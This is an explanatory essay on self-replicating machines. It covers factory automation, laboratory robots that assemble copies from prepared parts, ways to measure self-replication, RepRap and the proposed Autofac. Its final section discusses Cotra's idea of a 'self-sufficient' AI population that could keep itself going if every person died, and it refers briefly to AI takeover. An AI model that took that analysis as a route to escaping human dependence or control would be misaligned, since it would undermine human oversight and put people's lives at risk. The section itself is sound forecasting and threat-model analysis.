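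The example leaves out breakdowns. If each of the 1,000 devices works 99.9% of the time and the row stops whenever one fails, the row runs only 37% of the time. Factories deal with this by storing half-finished products between machines, so that one failure doesn't stop everything, but that takes space and money. Even if the advantage fell from 1,000 to 100, humanoids couldn't compete in a task like this.

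A more serious limit is that the product must stay the same long enough to pay for the row. Drexler has in mind motions that machines repeat millions of times, in a setting designed around them. Some of the work at Liuzhou fits that description. At full output the plant would tighten about 20 million screws a year, and it has special equipment for this. But UBTECH chose movable workstations over a fixed line so it could build several models together. Eleven weeks after the plant opened, it unveiled the Walker S3, which has half the screws. A row of 1,000 devices designed around the older robot would already need rebuilding.

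Humanoids might be worth their cost for work that varies. *Robot hình người UBTech Walker S3 làm việc tối đa 8 giờ* says that specialized equipment may be faster and cheaper for one repeated operation, but that a humanoid can have the advantage if it moves between several stations without changes to the line. Lei Jun, the head of Xiaomi, gives the same reason for choosing humanoids. They can also work in existing factories, where the aisles, shelves and controls were made for people. Drexler partly agrees, describing humanoids as "a retrofit for the residual human jobs", the ones that simpler machines haven't taken over.

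He expects the number of such jobs to shrink as AI makes it cheaper to design special machines, with parts that computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can make. His evidence that this has begun is thin. He cites a Chinese maker of chess-playing robots who told the BBC that AI-assisted engineering had helped to cut costs from around $40,000 to $1,000. This is one businessman's account of one product, and it is about the robot rather than the machines that make it.

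Drexler also says that a person, or a robot with human-like adaptability, would have to assemble unique parts into the special machines. He considers this one of the hardest tasks to automate but one of the least important, because it isn't part of a factory's daily work. That is reasonable if the aim is to make cheap products, but a factory that copies itself has to do this work for every copy. A row of 1,000 single-motion devices means building, installing and adjusting 1,000 machines before the new factory makes its first robot.

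## Laboratory robots that copy themselves from prepared parts

None of the factories described so far makes a second set of the machines that work in it. Some small robots in university laboratories do build complete copies of themselves, but only because their designers made the task much easier. Each robot consists of a few large pieces. People make all the pieces in advance, and the robot only assembles them.

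### A copy in 135 seconds

Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian, engineers at Johns Hopkins University, built a series of such robots in the early 2000s. A person steered the first ones by remote control. With help from a high-school student, the two engineers then built one that worked on its own. Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian (2003) wrote in *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system* that they knew of no earlier robot that had replicated itself fully autonomously.

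It has four pieces: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a unit with the gripper and sensors. The robot works on a surface of 2 by 3 metres, where people have painted lines and set out the pieces of the copy at known spots. Freitas and Merkle reprint the full procedure of 24 steps, which comes down to this:

1. The robot follows a line until a light sensor detects the right tread, and closes its gripper on it.
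2. It turns until it finds another line and follows this to a silver spot, where the copy's controller is waiting.
3. It lets go of the tread and pushes it against the controller. Magnets and shaped blocks help the two pieces to line up and lock together.
4. It fetches the left tread and then the gripper unit in the same way, and drives back to the start.
5. Twenty seconds later the copy switches itself on, follows a line to the starting point and begins the same procedure.

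The whole job takes 135 seconds, or 45 seconds for each of the three pieces the robot fetches. In more than 20 trials, the robot made only a few slight gripping errors, which happened when people had placed the pieces inaccurately. NASA's 1980 study team had recommended a "fertility test" for such machines, in which the copy must also be able to make a copy. According to Suthakorn, all the copies passed the test.

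At three minutes per generation, one robot would become about a million in an hour, but people would have to make about four million pieces and set them out on a painted floor.

People also supply the information. The copy's controller comes with its program already installed, so nothing in the system copies the instructions, as von Neumann's copier would. Students in a 2003 course at Johns Hopkins worked on this problem. *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection* (Suthakorn and Chirikjian, 2006) describes three of the students' machines, which were meant to copy a control circuit from transistors and other simple components instead of using a ready-made microprocessor. One machine followed von Neumann's scheme. It read instructions from rows of black and white marks, three bits at a time, and assembled both a new circuit and a new set of marks. The other two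 had no instructions. Each component of the original circuit carried a black-and-white label, and as a reading head passed over the labels, feeders released matching components for the copy. Suthakorn and Chirikjian found this approach simpler and more robust.

In all three cases, the students had already built the motors, feeders and tracks around the circuit, and the machine didn't copy them. Suthakorn and Chirikjian compare this to deer, which reproduce without reproducing the forest. The comparison is a bit generous, because nobody had to build the forest.

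### Towers of cubes

Hod Lipson's group, then at Cornell University, used identical modules instead of four different pieces. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots that are towers of cubes about 10 centimetres wide. Each cube has two halves that swivel along a diagonal plane, so a tower can bend over like an arm. Every cube has a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, according to Weiss in Science News. The electromagnets let a cube grip or release its neighbour. Every cube also contains the complete program for replication, according to The Engineer.

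To make a copy, a tower of four cubes bends down to a feeding point, picks up a new cube, swings it across and adds it to the stack. The copy starts to move before it is complete and helps finish itself. The process takes about two and a half minutes, and people only put new cubes at the two feeding points. The cubes follow a fixed sequence of rotations, so new ones presumably have to be placed exactly. The robots also draw their power from contacts in the table, according to Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005).

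Neither robot makes any of its own parts. The Johns Hopkins robot has the more varied task because it has to find and carry three different pieces. Cornell's tower can copy its own shape with very little machinery around it, but each of its four parts is already a small robot.

### Copying directly, or by way of a factory

Suthakorn and Chirikjian also sorted self-replicating robots into classes. In direct replication, a robot builds an exact copy of itself in one generation. This class has four subgroups, which Freitas and Merkle describe:

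- *With fixtures*: unpowered aids, from simple hooks to frames that hold delicate parts, keep the pieces in position.
- *With a working subsystem*: a part of the copy starts to operate early and helps with the rest.
- *One robot without fixtures*: the copy usually has few or very simple pieces, because it is hard to position many of them accurately without help.
- *Several robots without fixtures*: a team can do several stages at once, but its members may get in each other's way. It also has to make several copies, since one new robot is not a new team.

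Cornell's towers fit the second subgroup. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) has a similar category, "self-assisted reproduction".

In indirect replication, the robots can't assemble copies of themselves, so they first build something that can. This may be an intermediate robot with abilities that the originals lack, or what Suthakorn calls a self-replicating factory, a set of automated workcells that then produces the robots. Unlike a fixture, a workcell can have its own motors. One of the early Johns Hopkins systems looks like a very small factory of this kind. A person steered a robot while it built fixtures, which then helped to assemble the copy automatically. The factory subgroup also includes designs, such as one by Chirikjian, in which robots sent to the Moon would build a factory there.

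In *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, Lipson and the mathematician Bryant Adams give an imaginary example of a robot replicating itself even though another robot makes the copy. There are three types of robot. Type A can build type B and can convert a B into a C, and type C can convert a B into an A. A single A builds two Bs and turns one of them into a C, which then turns the other B into an A. There are now two As, although no robot has built its own type. Counting this as self-replication seems right, because otherwise a lunar factory that made thousands of successors to the robots that founded it wouldn't qualify.

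These classes describe how robots make a copy, but not how much of it they receive ready-made. A row of workcells that snaps together four prepared pieces counts as a self-replicating factory, and so does one that starts from lunar soil. Indirect replication is therefore not a higher level than direct replication, although the most ambitious designs are indirect.

### How to measure the degree of self-replication

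Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, gives a simple measure of how much a robot does when it copies itself:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of a part

If the parts differ widely, he recommends using the most complex one. Complexity could be the number of solid pieces in a part, the effort or energy needed to make it, or the length of the computer program that would produce it.

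An older formula by Lee, Moses and Chirikjian takes more account of differences between parts. *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques* (2017) gives it as:

D = (Cmin ÷ Cmax) × (Ctotal ÷ Cave) × (1 ÷ Cave)

Cmin and Cmax are the complexities of the simplest and most complex parts, Ctotal is the total complexity of all the parts, and Cave is their average complexity. The middle term is the number of parts. So D rises with the number of parts, and falls as the parts become more complex on average or differ more in complexity.

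Suppose a robot contains 500 basic elements, each with a complexity of 1. In the first row of the table, people have already joined these elements into five modules of 100. In the second row, the robot starts from the 500 loose elements. The robot in the third row also starts from 500 parts, but one is a ready-made chip with a complexity of 100.

| What the robot starts from | Total complexity | Chirikjian's ratio | D |
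|---|---|---|---|
| 5 modules of 100 elements each | 500 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 500 single elements | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 499 single elements and one chip | 599 | 6 | 4.2 |

The first two robots are identical once finished, but the second scores 100 times as high on Chirikjian's ratio and 10,000 times as high on D. The third row is more surprising, because a single chip removes almost all the credit for handling 499 simple parts. A complexity of 100 is also very low for a chip, since even a cheap one has many thousands of transistors. Any robot that receives its processor ready-made will get a low score, however many simple parts it assembles.

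D depends on the unit of complexity. If every element counted as 2 instead of 1, all the values of D in the table would halve, while Chirikjian's ratio would stay the same. If a robot's complexity is just the sum of its parts' complexities, his ratio can't exceed the number of parts. Cornell's tower would then score 4, and the Johns Hopkins robot at most 4. Chirikjian suggests that existing artificial replicators might score in the tens or hundreds, but robots like these could only do so if the way their parts work together also counted. He allows for this, since a gearbox can do things that a pile of gears can't. He suggests a score in the millions for a bacterium, counting molecules such as amino acids as its parts.

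Chirikjian uses entropy, a measure of disorder, to account for how neatly the parts have been laid out, which neither formula covers. If a part is equally likely to lie in any of N positions, its entropy is log₂ N bits. A part that could be in any of 1,000 places and 36 orientations has an entropy of about 15 bits. If it looks the same after every quarter turn, only nine of those orientations are different, and the entropy falls by 2 bits. A part that is always in the same position has zero entropy. The painted lines and fixed positions at Johns Hopkins removed nearly all of this disorder before the robot began.

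Adams and Lipson measure self-replicability without considering parts. They compare how common a thing becomes if one is present at the start with how common it becomes if none is, and take the logarithm of the ratio. In one of their examples, a pattern on a ring of cells turns up 13 times if it is present at the start and 7 times if it isn't, so its self-replicability is ln(13 ÷ 7), or about 0.62. A value of zero would mean the pattern's initial presence had no effect on how common it became.

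This measure works well for patterns and crystals, which can also form by themselves. A robot never forms by itself, so the second number is zero and the ratio is infinite (or undefined) for every robot that can copy itself. The measure is more useful for comparing how well one robot copies itself in different surroundings. Adams and Lipson expect the Johns Hopkins robot to score highly on its own track and about zero anywhere else.

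Adams and Lipson also disagree with Chirikjian's group about the role of people. The group calls a system "replicating", but not "self-replicating", if an outside agent controls any of the process. For Adams and Lipson, it doesn't matter who is in control, or whether new cubes come from a large store or a person's hand.

### Later modular robots

Later work at Johns Hopkins tried to simplify the parts. *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot with no microprocessor, which would matter a lot for a measure based on the most complex part. Another prototype from 2007 assembled a copy of itself from six subsystems.

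*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes robots designed to build both large structures and more robots. The main building block is a hollow cube about 10 centimetres wide that weighs 65 grams and carries power and signals through its faces. Other modules contain a battery and processor, a joint, or a gripper. Together they form a robot that moves like an inchworm over a lattice of cubes.

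The main reason for the robots to multiply is that large jobs take a single robot too long. If the side of a cubic structure doubles, the robot has to carry eight times as many blocks about twice as far, so the work takes 16 times as long. If the number of robots doubles too, the time increases only eightfold. With larger robots that carry whole groups of blocks, Abdel-Rahman and colleagues calculate that it would increase only fourfold. They built the modules and one robot, using bought motors and circuit boards ordered from a manufacturer, but demonstrated self-replication only in simulation.

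Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, has worked on robots that grow. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots made from magnetic bars that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Six bars crawled together and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. It then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. The robot could also drop a bar with a flat battery and replace it. A person controlled the bars from a keyboard, and the folding needed a ledge to crawl off and an obstacle to lean on. The group changed these surroundings repeatedly over 37 attempts.

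This is growth, but one experiment came close to copying. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood above a slot, reached down and lifted a flat arrangement of six bars, which then joined into a new tetrahedron. In the final set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts.

In *Robotic Budding*, the same laboratory went on to make full copies of two robots, a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal". Each module has two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. The parent crawls from one loose module to the next until it has attached as many modules as it started with. The new modules fold from a flat shape into a second body, and then parent and copy twist apart. Unlike in the Cornell experiment, the modules lie loose on the floor and carry their own power. But a human operator had to find the modules and choose every step and turn the parent took to collect them.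 Each design has succeeded once, and nobody has yet tested whether a copy can make another copy. By the Johns Hopkins group's rule, these robots are replicating but not self-replicating.

### Who makes the modules?

An obvious objection to all these demonstrations is that making the parts is the hard step, and it was done beforehand. *Evolution of Things* (2011) calls joining ready-made elements "self-assembling" and keeps the term "self-replication" for reproducing the elements themselves. By that definition, none of these robots self-replicates. The paper says that copying the elements is unsolved "even in principle" because motors, gears and electronics are so complex. That seems too strong, since industry as a whole already makes all of them, along with the machines that produce them. But industry needs a great deal of equipment to do this, and the Cornell demonstration included none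 of it.

Chirikjian accepts that stacking a few complex modules is far less impressive than what a bacterium does, but he calls this a difference in degree, not type. A bacterium also needs materials from its surroundings, including water and complicated molecules such as amino acids and sugars. Lipson made a similar point about viruses, which depend on very specific surroundings, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. Chirikjian also sees an advantage in supplying some parts from outside, because robots that need them can't multiply out of control.

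This is a good argument against refusing to call the robots self-replicating, but it doesn't make them much more independent. Amino acids can form without life, and other organisms make them in huge quantities, whereas the cubes come only from people using factories vastly more complicated than the robots. In this respect, a tower of cubes is no more independent than a Fanuc arm, which also needs chips made elsewhere and is much harder to assemble.

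Freitas and Merkle describe a proposal by the engineer Toth-Fejel for closing the gap gradually. Researchers would start with a few complex parts in an orderly environment. Each time the robot copied itself, they would double the number of parts, halve the complexity of each one, and make the environment less orderly. Starting from four parts, seven doublings would lead to a robot with 512 parts. The Johns Hopkins robot had four pieces in 2003, and Columbia's two robots had three and five modules in 2026.

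## Small machines meant to make their own parts: RepRap and the Autofac

RepRap is a 3D printer that makes many of the parts for a copy of itself, but a person has to assemble them. This is the reverse of what the laboratory robots do. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project in 2004, and his team gave the designs away so that anyone could build and copy the machine.

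RepRap melts a plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers to build a part. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, compare the printer to a flower and the people who assemble its copies to the bees that pollinate it. The people's reward is whatever else the printer can make for them. The printer needs their help because machines can make parts accurately for hours on end but struggle with handling tasks that a small child finds easy.

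Bowyer's team chose printing over milling with replication in mind. A milling machine needs a massive cast base to withstand the force of cutting, and a self-replicating one would have to make that base too. Printing takes very little force, so a light frame is enough. The team also ruled out printers that use lasers or inkjet heads, because RepRap was unlikely to be able to make either.

### How much of itself RepRap prints

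In 2008 the first model, Darwin, printed all but one of the plastic parts for a second machine. The second machine printed the last part, a belt tensioner, for itself and worked as well as Darwin, whose plastic parts had come from a commercial printer.

Darwin makes 13% of its parts by number, or 48% if nuts, bolts and washers are excluded. Out of every 100 parts, about 73 are fasteners, 13 are printed and 14 are other bought parts. The counts come from Sells's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*. Jones and colleagues note that people could glue the machine together instead of bolting it, though that would make repairs harder. The share would then be close to 48% by either count, although RepRap would be making almost no additional parts. The RepRap website gives 70%, which may describe a later model.

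The share is probably lower than 48% by mass. The second model, Mendel, weighs 7 kilograms, and its printed parts have a volume of 1,110 millilitres. Even if they were solid plastic, they would weigh about 1.4 kilograms, or 20% of the machine. Printing them takes roughly 60 to 75 hours, so one RepRap could make the plastic parts for a copy about every three days.

The vitamins include motors, electronics, steel rods, belts and a power supply. Some users replaced Mendel's rolling bearings with plain ones, which raised the share of printed parts from 48% to 57%. But the nozzle can't be plastic, because it has to be hotter than the melting point of the plastic passing through it, so people make it from brass. The RepRap team has shown experimentally that the machine could print electric circuits, but not the chips that go in them.

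Jones and colleagues estimate that the number of RepRaps and similar printers grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling roughly every three months. They couldn't tell how many were copies made by other RepRaps, since many people built or bought printers that could make RepRap parts but few of their own parts. By 2016 hardly any owners were printing more printers, according to Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016), and buying a mass-produced machine based on RepRap cost much less than making one at home.

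### A machine shop in a shed

The engineer Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, proposes a machine that would do both the fabrication and the assembly. He calls it the Autofac, a name from science fiction. It would be a metal shed about a metre on each side, containing:

- a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, with a mobile base and a set of hand tools
- a computer-controlled lathe and milling machine
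- a grinder for sharpening tools and making ball bearings
- an oven for hardening steel
- machines for drawing wire, rolling sheet metal and pressing parts together
- attachments for cutting gears, rolling screw threads and winding motors.

An AI model in a distant data centre would run the shed, using ordinary software to plan the project and control the tools. If it got stuck, it would ask a person for help.

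To start a copy, someone puts a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts through the front door. The Autofac builds an empty shed against its back door and spends about a month filling it with machines. This produces a second Autofac and roughly 10 kilograms of scrap metal and used lubricant. Between copies, it could earn money by making metal parts to order.

Nobody has built an Autofac, so all the figures in the table are estimates or design targets.

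| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 50 kg | A 6,250 kg machine shop shrunk to a fifth of its length, width and height |
| Supplies for one copy | 60 kg | Feynman's estimate, without a full parts list |
| Make-up of the supplies | 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, 2% everything else | Scaled down from the US economy |
| Replication time | Five weeks | Calculated from a machinist's working time |
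| Power | 3 kW, day and night | Feynman's estimate, with no working shown |
| Copies before it wears out | At least seven | Design target |

Feynman's estimate of five weeks starts from the price of the machines in an ordinary machine shop. He subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages, which gives about a year of work for one machinist. A professional machinist he asked agreed. Machines a fifth of the size should be five times as fast, because their tools move at the same speed over a fifth of the distance. Working day and night cuts the time by another factor of four, but Feynman then doubles it because the robot is clumsier than a person. A year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

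The assumption that the robot would take only twice as long as a person looks optimistic. UBTECH reports about the same slowdown for its humanoids in easy jobs like stacking boxes, and machining is much harder. If the robot took ten times as long as a person, a copy would take half a year, and one Autofac would become four after a year instead of a thousand. Feynman also acknowledges that machine tool makers may use labour-saving equipment that he forgot to include.

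### A gear and a motor

RepRap prints its own gears, with teeth as small as 1.5 millimetres. The Autofac would cut gears from steel and harden them in its oven. Both machines start with delivered material, and a motor is much harder to make from it than a gear. The Autofac entries below are partly guesswork because Feynman gives no motor design.

| Part of the motor | RepRap | Autofac |
|---|---|---|
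| Shaft | Bought | Turned from delivered steel |
| Bearings | Bought | Ground from delivered steel |
| Core | Bought | Cut from rolled sheet, if the delivered steel has the right magnetic properties |
| Windings | Bought | Wound from delivered copper wire |
| Magnets, if needed | Bought | Delivered |
| Control electronics | Bought | Delivered |
| Bracket that holds the motor | Printed | Machined from steel |
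| Assembly | A person | The robot |

RepRap makes only the bracket, while the Autofac would do most of the mechanical work. But printers may be catching up. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have printed a working motor, according to a Futurism article reposted in BrothersJudd Blog's *THAT WAS EASY* (2026). A RepRap that could print motors would still need electronics to run them.

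### Would the copies get worse?

Going from one machine to a billion takes 30 generations. If every Autofac were 10% less accurate than its parent, errors would be 17 times as large by the end. A reader of the proposal asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit as precise as its own, to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. If not, someone would have to deliver the bits, and probably so many other parts that the Autofac would mostly assemble things made elsewhere.

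Feynman replied that toolmakers had solved this problem between 1750 and 1840. Hackaday's *The precision upon which civilizations are built* (2018) explains that a well-designed machine tool can make a part more precise than itself. Flat metal plates are a simple example of how rough tools can produce precision. If a worker rubs two plates together with abrasive powder between them, they wear until they fit, but one may be slightly hollow and the other slightly domed. So the worker adds a third plate and rubs all three against each other in turn. Two hollow plates can't fit together, and neither can two domed ones, so all three pairs fit only when every plate is flat.

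The Autofac's robot would do this rubbing, which machinists call lapping. Feynman had forgotten to include abrasive powder in the supplies and added it after the question. Lapping seems a good answer in principle, but it takes time. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 4* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, Carl's father, who expected that building ever smaller machines would be "a very long and very difficult program" because accuracy would have to be restored at each step. The Autofac would stay the same size, which should make restoring accuracy easier. RepRap leaves this work to people, who adjust each new printer with screws and measure the results with bought callipers.

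### Are there enough tools in the shed?

Machine shops can probably copy themselves if skilled people run them. Freitas and Merkle report that an engineer named Bradley, consulting for NASA in 1980, concluded that a shop with knowledgeable operators and enough raw materials could copy itself completely. Hobbyists have built a lathe, a drill press and a milling machine from simpler tools.

A commenter who had worked in automated machining thought that Feynman's list of tools was far too short. For example, the Autofac needs hard dies to draw wire through, and these are very difficult to make on a lathe or milling machine. Factories often shape such hard parts with electric sparks or chemicals. Making steel from rock would also require furnace linings, and protecting machines from rust might require metal coatings. The commenter estimated that excellent engineers would need 100 to 1,000 years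 of work just to automate making almost any metal part, and much more for a system that also made its own supplies.

Feynman's answer is to use simpler designs, many of them a century old. Modern factories cut steel with carbide, a very hard material, but hardened steel can also cut softer steel. When a steel tool wears down, the Autofac could soften it in the oven, reshape it and harden it again. Feynman thinks four sizes of screw would be enough and only flexible wires would need plastic. Another commenter pointed out that the steel used for such tools contains uncommon metals, so the Autofac would need a delivery of the right alloy or have to use worse tools.

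Feynman doesn't plan for the Autofac to make its own chips, which may be wise. Szabo warns in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that trying to make even the last 1% of parts could lead to the ever-growing parts list that NASA's team described. But the data centre that runs the Autofac is also full of chips, and the 60 kilograms don't include it.

### Blunt tools and tangled shavings

The commenter with machining experience also described how much help automated machines need. At their former company, robotic cells often ran for six hours or more without anyone touching them. But once or twice a shift, a worker had to replace the cutting tips and spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size. Workers sometimes had to clear long metal shavings every 15 minutes. If a part was dirty when the machine measured it, the machine could make the wrong adjustment and ruin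 the next one or two parts.

Feynman replied that a pair of robot arms could do these jobs and that programmers could fix each software fault just once for all Autofacs. It is less clear whether AI can direct the arms well enough. Karvonen (2025), in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, tested models on a basic manufacturing task, and all of them did badly at physical reasoning. But models have improved greatly since that test in April 2025. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* notes that language models can already watch a scene and choose a robot arm's next action.

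People would still have to solve problems that the AI couldn't. If every Autofac needed an hour of help a month, about six full-time workers could look after a thousand of them, but a billion would need more than six million workers. Feynman hopes that the AI will learn from each answer, so that the help each Autofac needs falls faster than the number of Autofacs grows. He calls this "a hope and only a hope".

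Wear should matter less. If each Autofac broke down for good after making seven copies, the population would grow 1.99-fold every five weeks instead of doubling. Breakdowns before the first or second copy would be much more damaging, because a machine has to make at least one working copy just to replace itself.

### Is self-replication worth it?

Feynman suggests starting with one Autofac on Baffin Island, a large, thinly populated island in the Canadian Arctic. After a year there would be a thousand, which would start building windmills and a steel mill. Two years later there would be a billion. People would then need to supply only a "starter pack" for each copy, containing everything except the steel. Feynman says the pack would weigh about a kilogram, but the lubricant alone, at 6% of a 60-kilogram Autofac, would weigh 3.6 kilograms.

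Even at a kilogram each, a billion packs would weigh a million tonnes. A billion Autofacs would also use 3 terawatts of electricity, a little less than the world's average consumption. Feynman overestimated how much large windmills would help. He wrote that a windmill's output rises with the fifth power of its height, so doubling the height would give 32 times as much power. A commenter corrected the exponent to roughly 2.4, which gives only about five times as much.

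Other commenters questioned the economics. Industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, and companies chose their methods because they were cheap. If engineers fit industry into a shed by giving up carbide tools and moulded plastic, its products will probably cost more. Feynman thinks fast replication would more than make up for this. By his estimates, a full-size robotic machine shop would copy itself in 25 weeks, and after two years one shop would have grown to 100 tonnes of machinery and one Autofac to 50,000 tonnes. The Autofac would grow that fast only if the supply of starter packs and electricity kept up and the AI could do a machinist's job.

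Ordinary factories can also mass-produce robots cheaply, as they did with 3D printers, without the robots having to copy themselves. Defenders of self-replication reply that people still have to set up those factories, and that machines that did this themselves could multiply without more human labour. Setup makes up most of the cost of installing an industrial robot, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, but AI could make it cheaper in ordinary factories too. RepRap's history doesn't settle the argument, because every copy needed hours of a person's time. The case for self-replication would be much stronger if a machine could do that work as well.

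No company seems to have announced an attempt to build an Autofac in 2025 or 2026, and Feynman has said that he will leave the job to someone else. A start-up called 1872, founded by former SpaceX engineers, plans to open a prototype robotic factory for steel frames in 2027. iXBT's *Бывшие инженеры SpaceX строят роботизированный завод для стальных деталей* (2026) reports that welding a frame takes two to four hours, but fitting the pieces together beforehand can take four or five days. The company wants to automate the fitting first, and may stop at 80% automation if going further isn't worth the cost. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) reports that another company, Atomic Machines, has raised $250 million for a system that builds tiny machines from code. Neither company appears to be trying to make a machine that copies itself. Feynman thinks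 humanoids may be the first machines to do that, by gradually replacing the workers in the factories that build them.

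## An industry on Earth that could grow without people

The Autofac would get chips, lubricant and the AI that runs it from the rest of the economy. An industry that included the chip factories, refineries and data centres would have no outside supplier. But people do much of the work in today's industry, and nobody knows how much of that industry could keep running without them.

Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. Copying an AI program takes very little work, but each copy needs a computer to run on, so the definition covers most of heavy industry. Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, points out that AIs that killed everyone before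 becoming self-sufficient would soon stop running too.

The table lists what such a population would have to do, mostly following Cotra.

| | To keep going | To grow |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Repair and replace power plants and the grid | Build new power sources |
| Chips | Replace chips that fail | Mine pure quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips |
| Buildings | Maintain data centres and factories | Construct more |
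| Robots | Repair them | Make more, from ore onwards |
| Software | Keep it running | Fit more copies onto the same chips |
| Surroundings | Cope with heat, pollution and solar storms | Find substitutes for scarce materials |

The software improvements would come first, because they need no construction, but Cotra expects them to run out eventually.

Cotra's definition depends on what machines are doing as well as on what they could do. Suppose AI systems could run power plants through robots, but people had kept those jobs. If the people died, the robots might not be there to take over. Cotra is happy with this because she expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate within a couple of years of being able to. Under her definition, an industry could also stop being self-sufficient just by hiring people back.

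### What happens if the people leave

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later proposed three thresholds that a sector of the economy could reach. A sector reaches *adequacy* when its machines could produce something, however little, with no people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner only makes a chess computer play worse.

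The numbers below are invented, for a sector that produces 100 units with people and AIs together.

| Output without people | Output without AIs | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | None |
| 2 | 5 | Adequacy |
| 30 | 5 | Parity |
| 105 | 5 | Supremacy |

Farming fits the first row. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall to zero without people, because tractors need people to operate them.

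A sector can't reach parity without adequacy, or supremacy without parity, but different sectors can be at different stages. Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She thinks research is very close to adequacy and may have reached it already. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely do it.

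Adequacy in production is also slightly weaker than self-sufficiency. If an industry's machines last ten years on average, it has to replace a tenth of them every year to stay the same size. An industry that could replace only a twentieth each year without people would pass the adequacy test but still shrink.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated in June 2026 when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

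Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years earlier he had watched small delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no great breakthrough. Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype that can do what people do to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

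Part of the disagreement is about a different kind of technology. Cotra also gives some weight to the possibility that superintelligent AI could skip most of ordinary industry by designing tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee suspects that such a technology would take decades to develop.

### Hands or brains?

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. Lee places more importance on the body, especially the hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control of force. One way to test whether the AI or the body is the limit is to have a person control the robot. If the robot can then do a job that it can't do under AI control, its hands are good enough for that job.

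*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes an argument of this kind. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remotely controlled machines to perform surgery and build underwater structures. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. This is good evidence that crude hands can do a great deal, but it doesn't show that they could do every job in a chip factory, or do it quickly.

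Recent results in robotics also favour Cotra's side. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after training on demonstrations in which people steered them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, found that general-purpose models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller trained for movement. Anthropic attributes its models' progress with a robot dog to general improvements, not to any special effort on robotics.

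But robots still can't do most of the work. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated the best robot they could find for each of 14 tasks, leaving out robots that follow a script or are controlled by a human operator.

| Rating in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects precisely, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
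| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking and placing varied items, underwater inspection |

The three tasks most like building a machine (furniture, cables and small objects) are all in the bottom two groups. In the best furniture demonstration, a robot held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across the challenge tasks, and took about five times as long as a person to use a key.

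Rivière and Denain think the main problem is poor *transfer*, meaning that robots struggle with objects, places and tasks they haven't trained on. They consider speed less important because a slow robot can work longer hours. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed, but these robots repeat the same job in a factory. A company can often arrange a factory or warehouse to avoid surprises. An industry without people would have to deal with them, so poor transfer matters even more for self-sufficiency than for profit.

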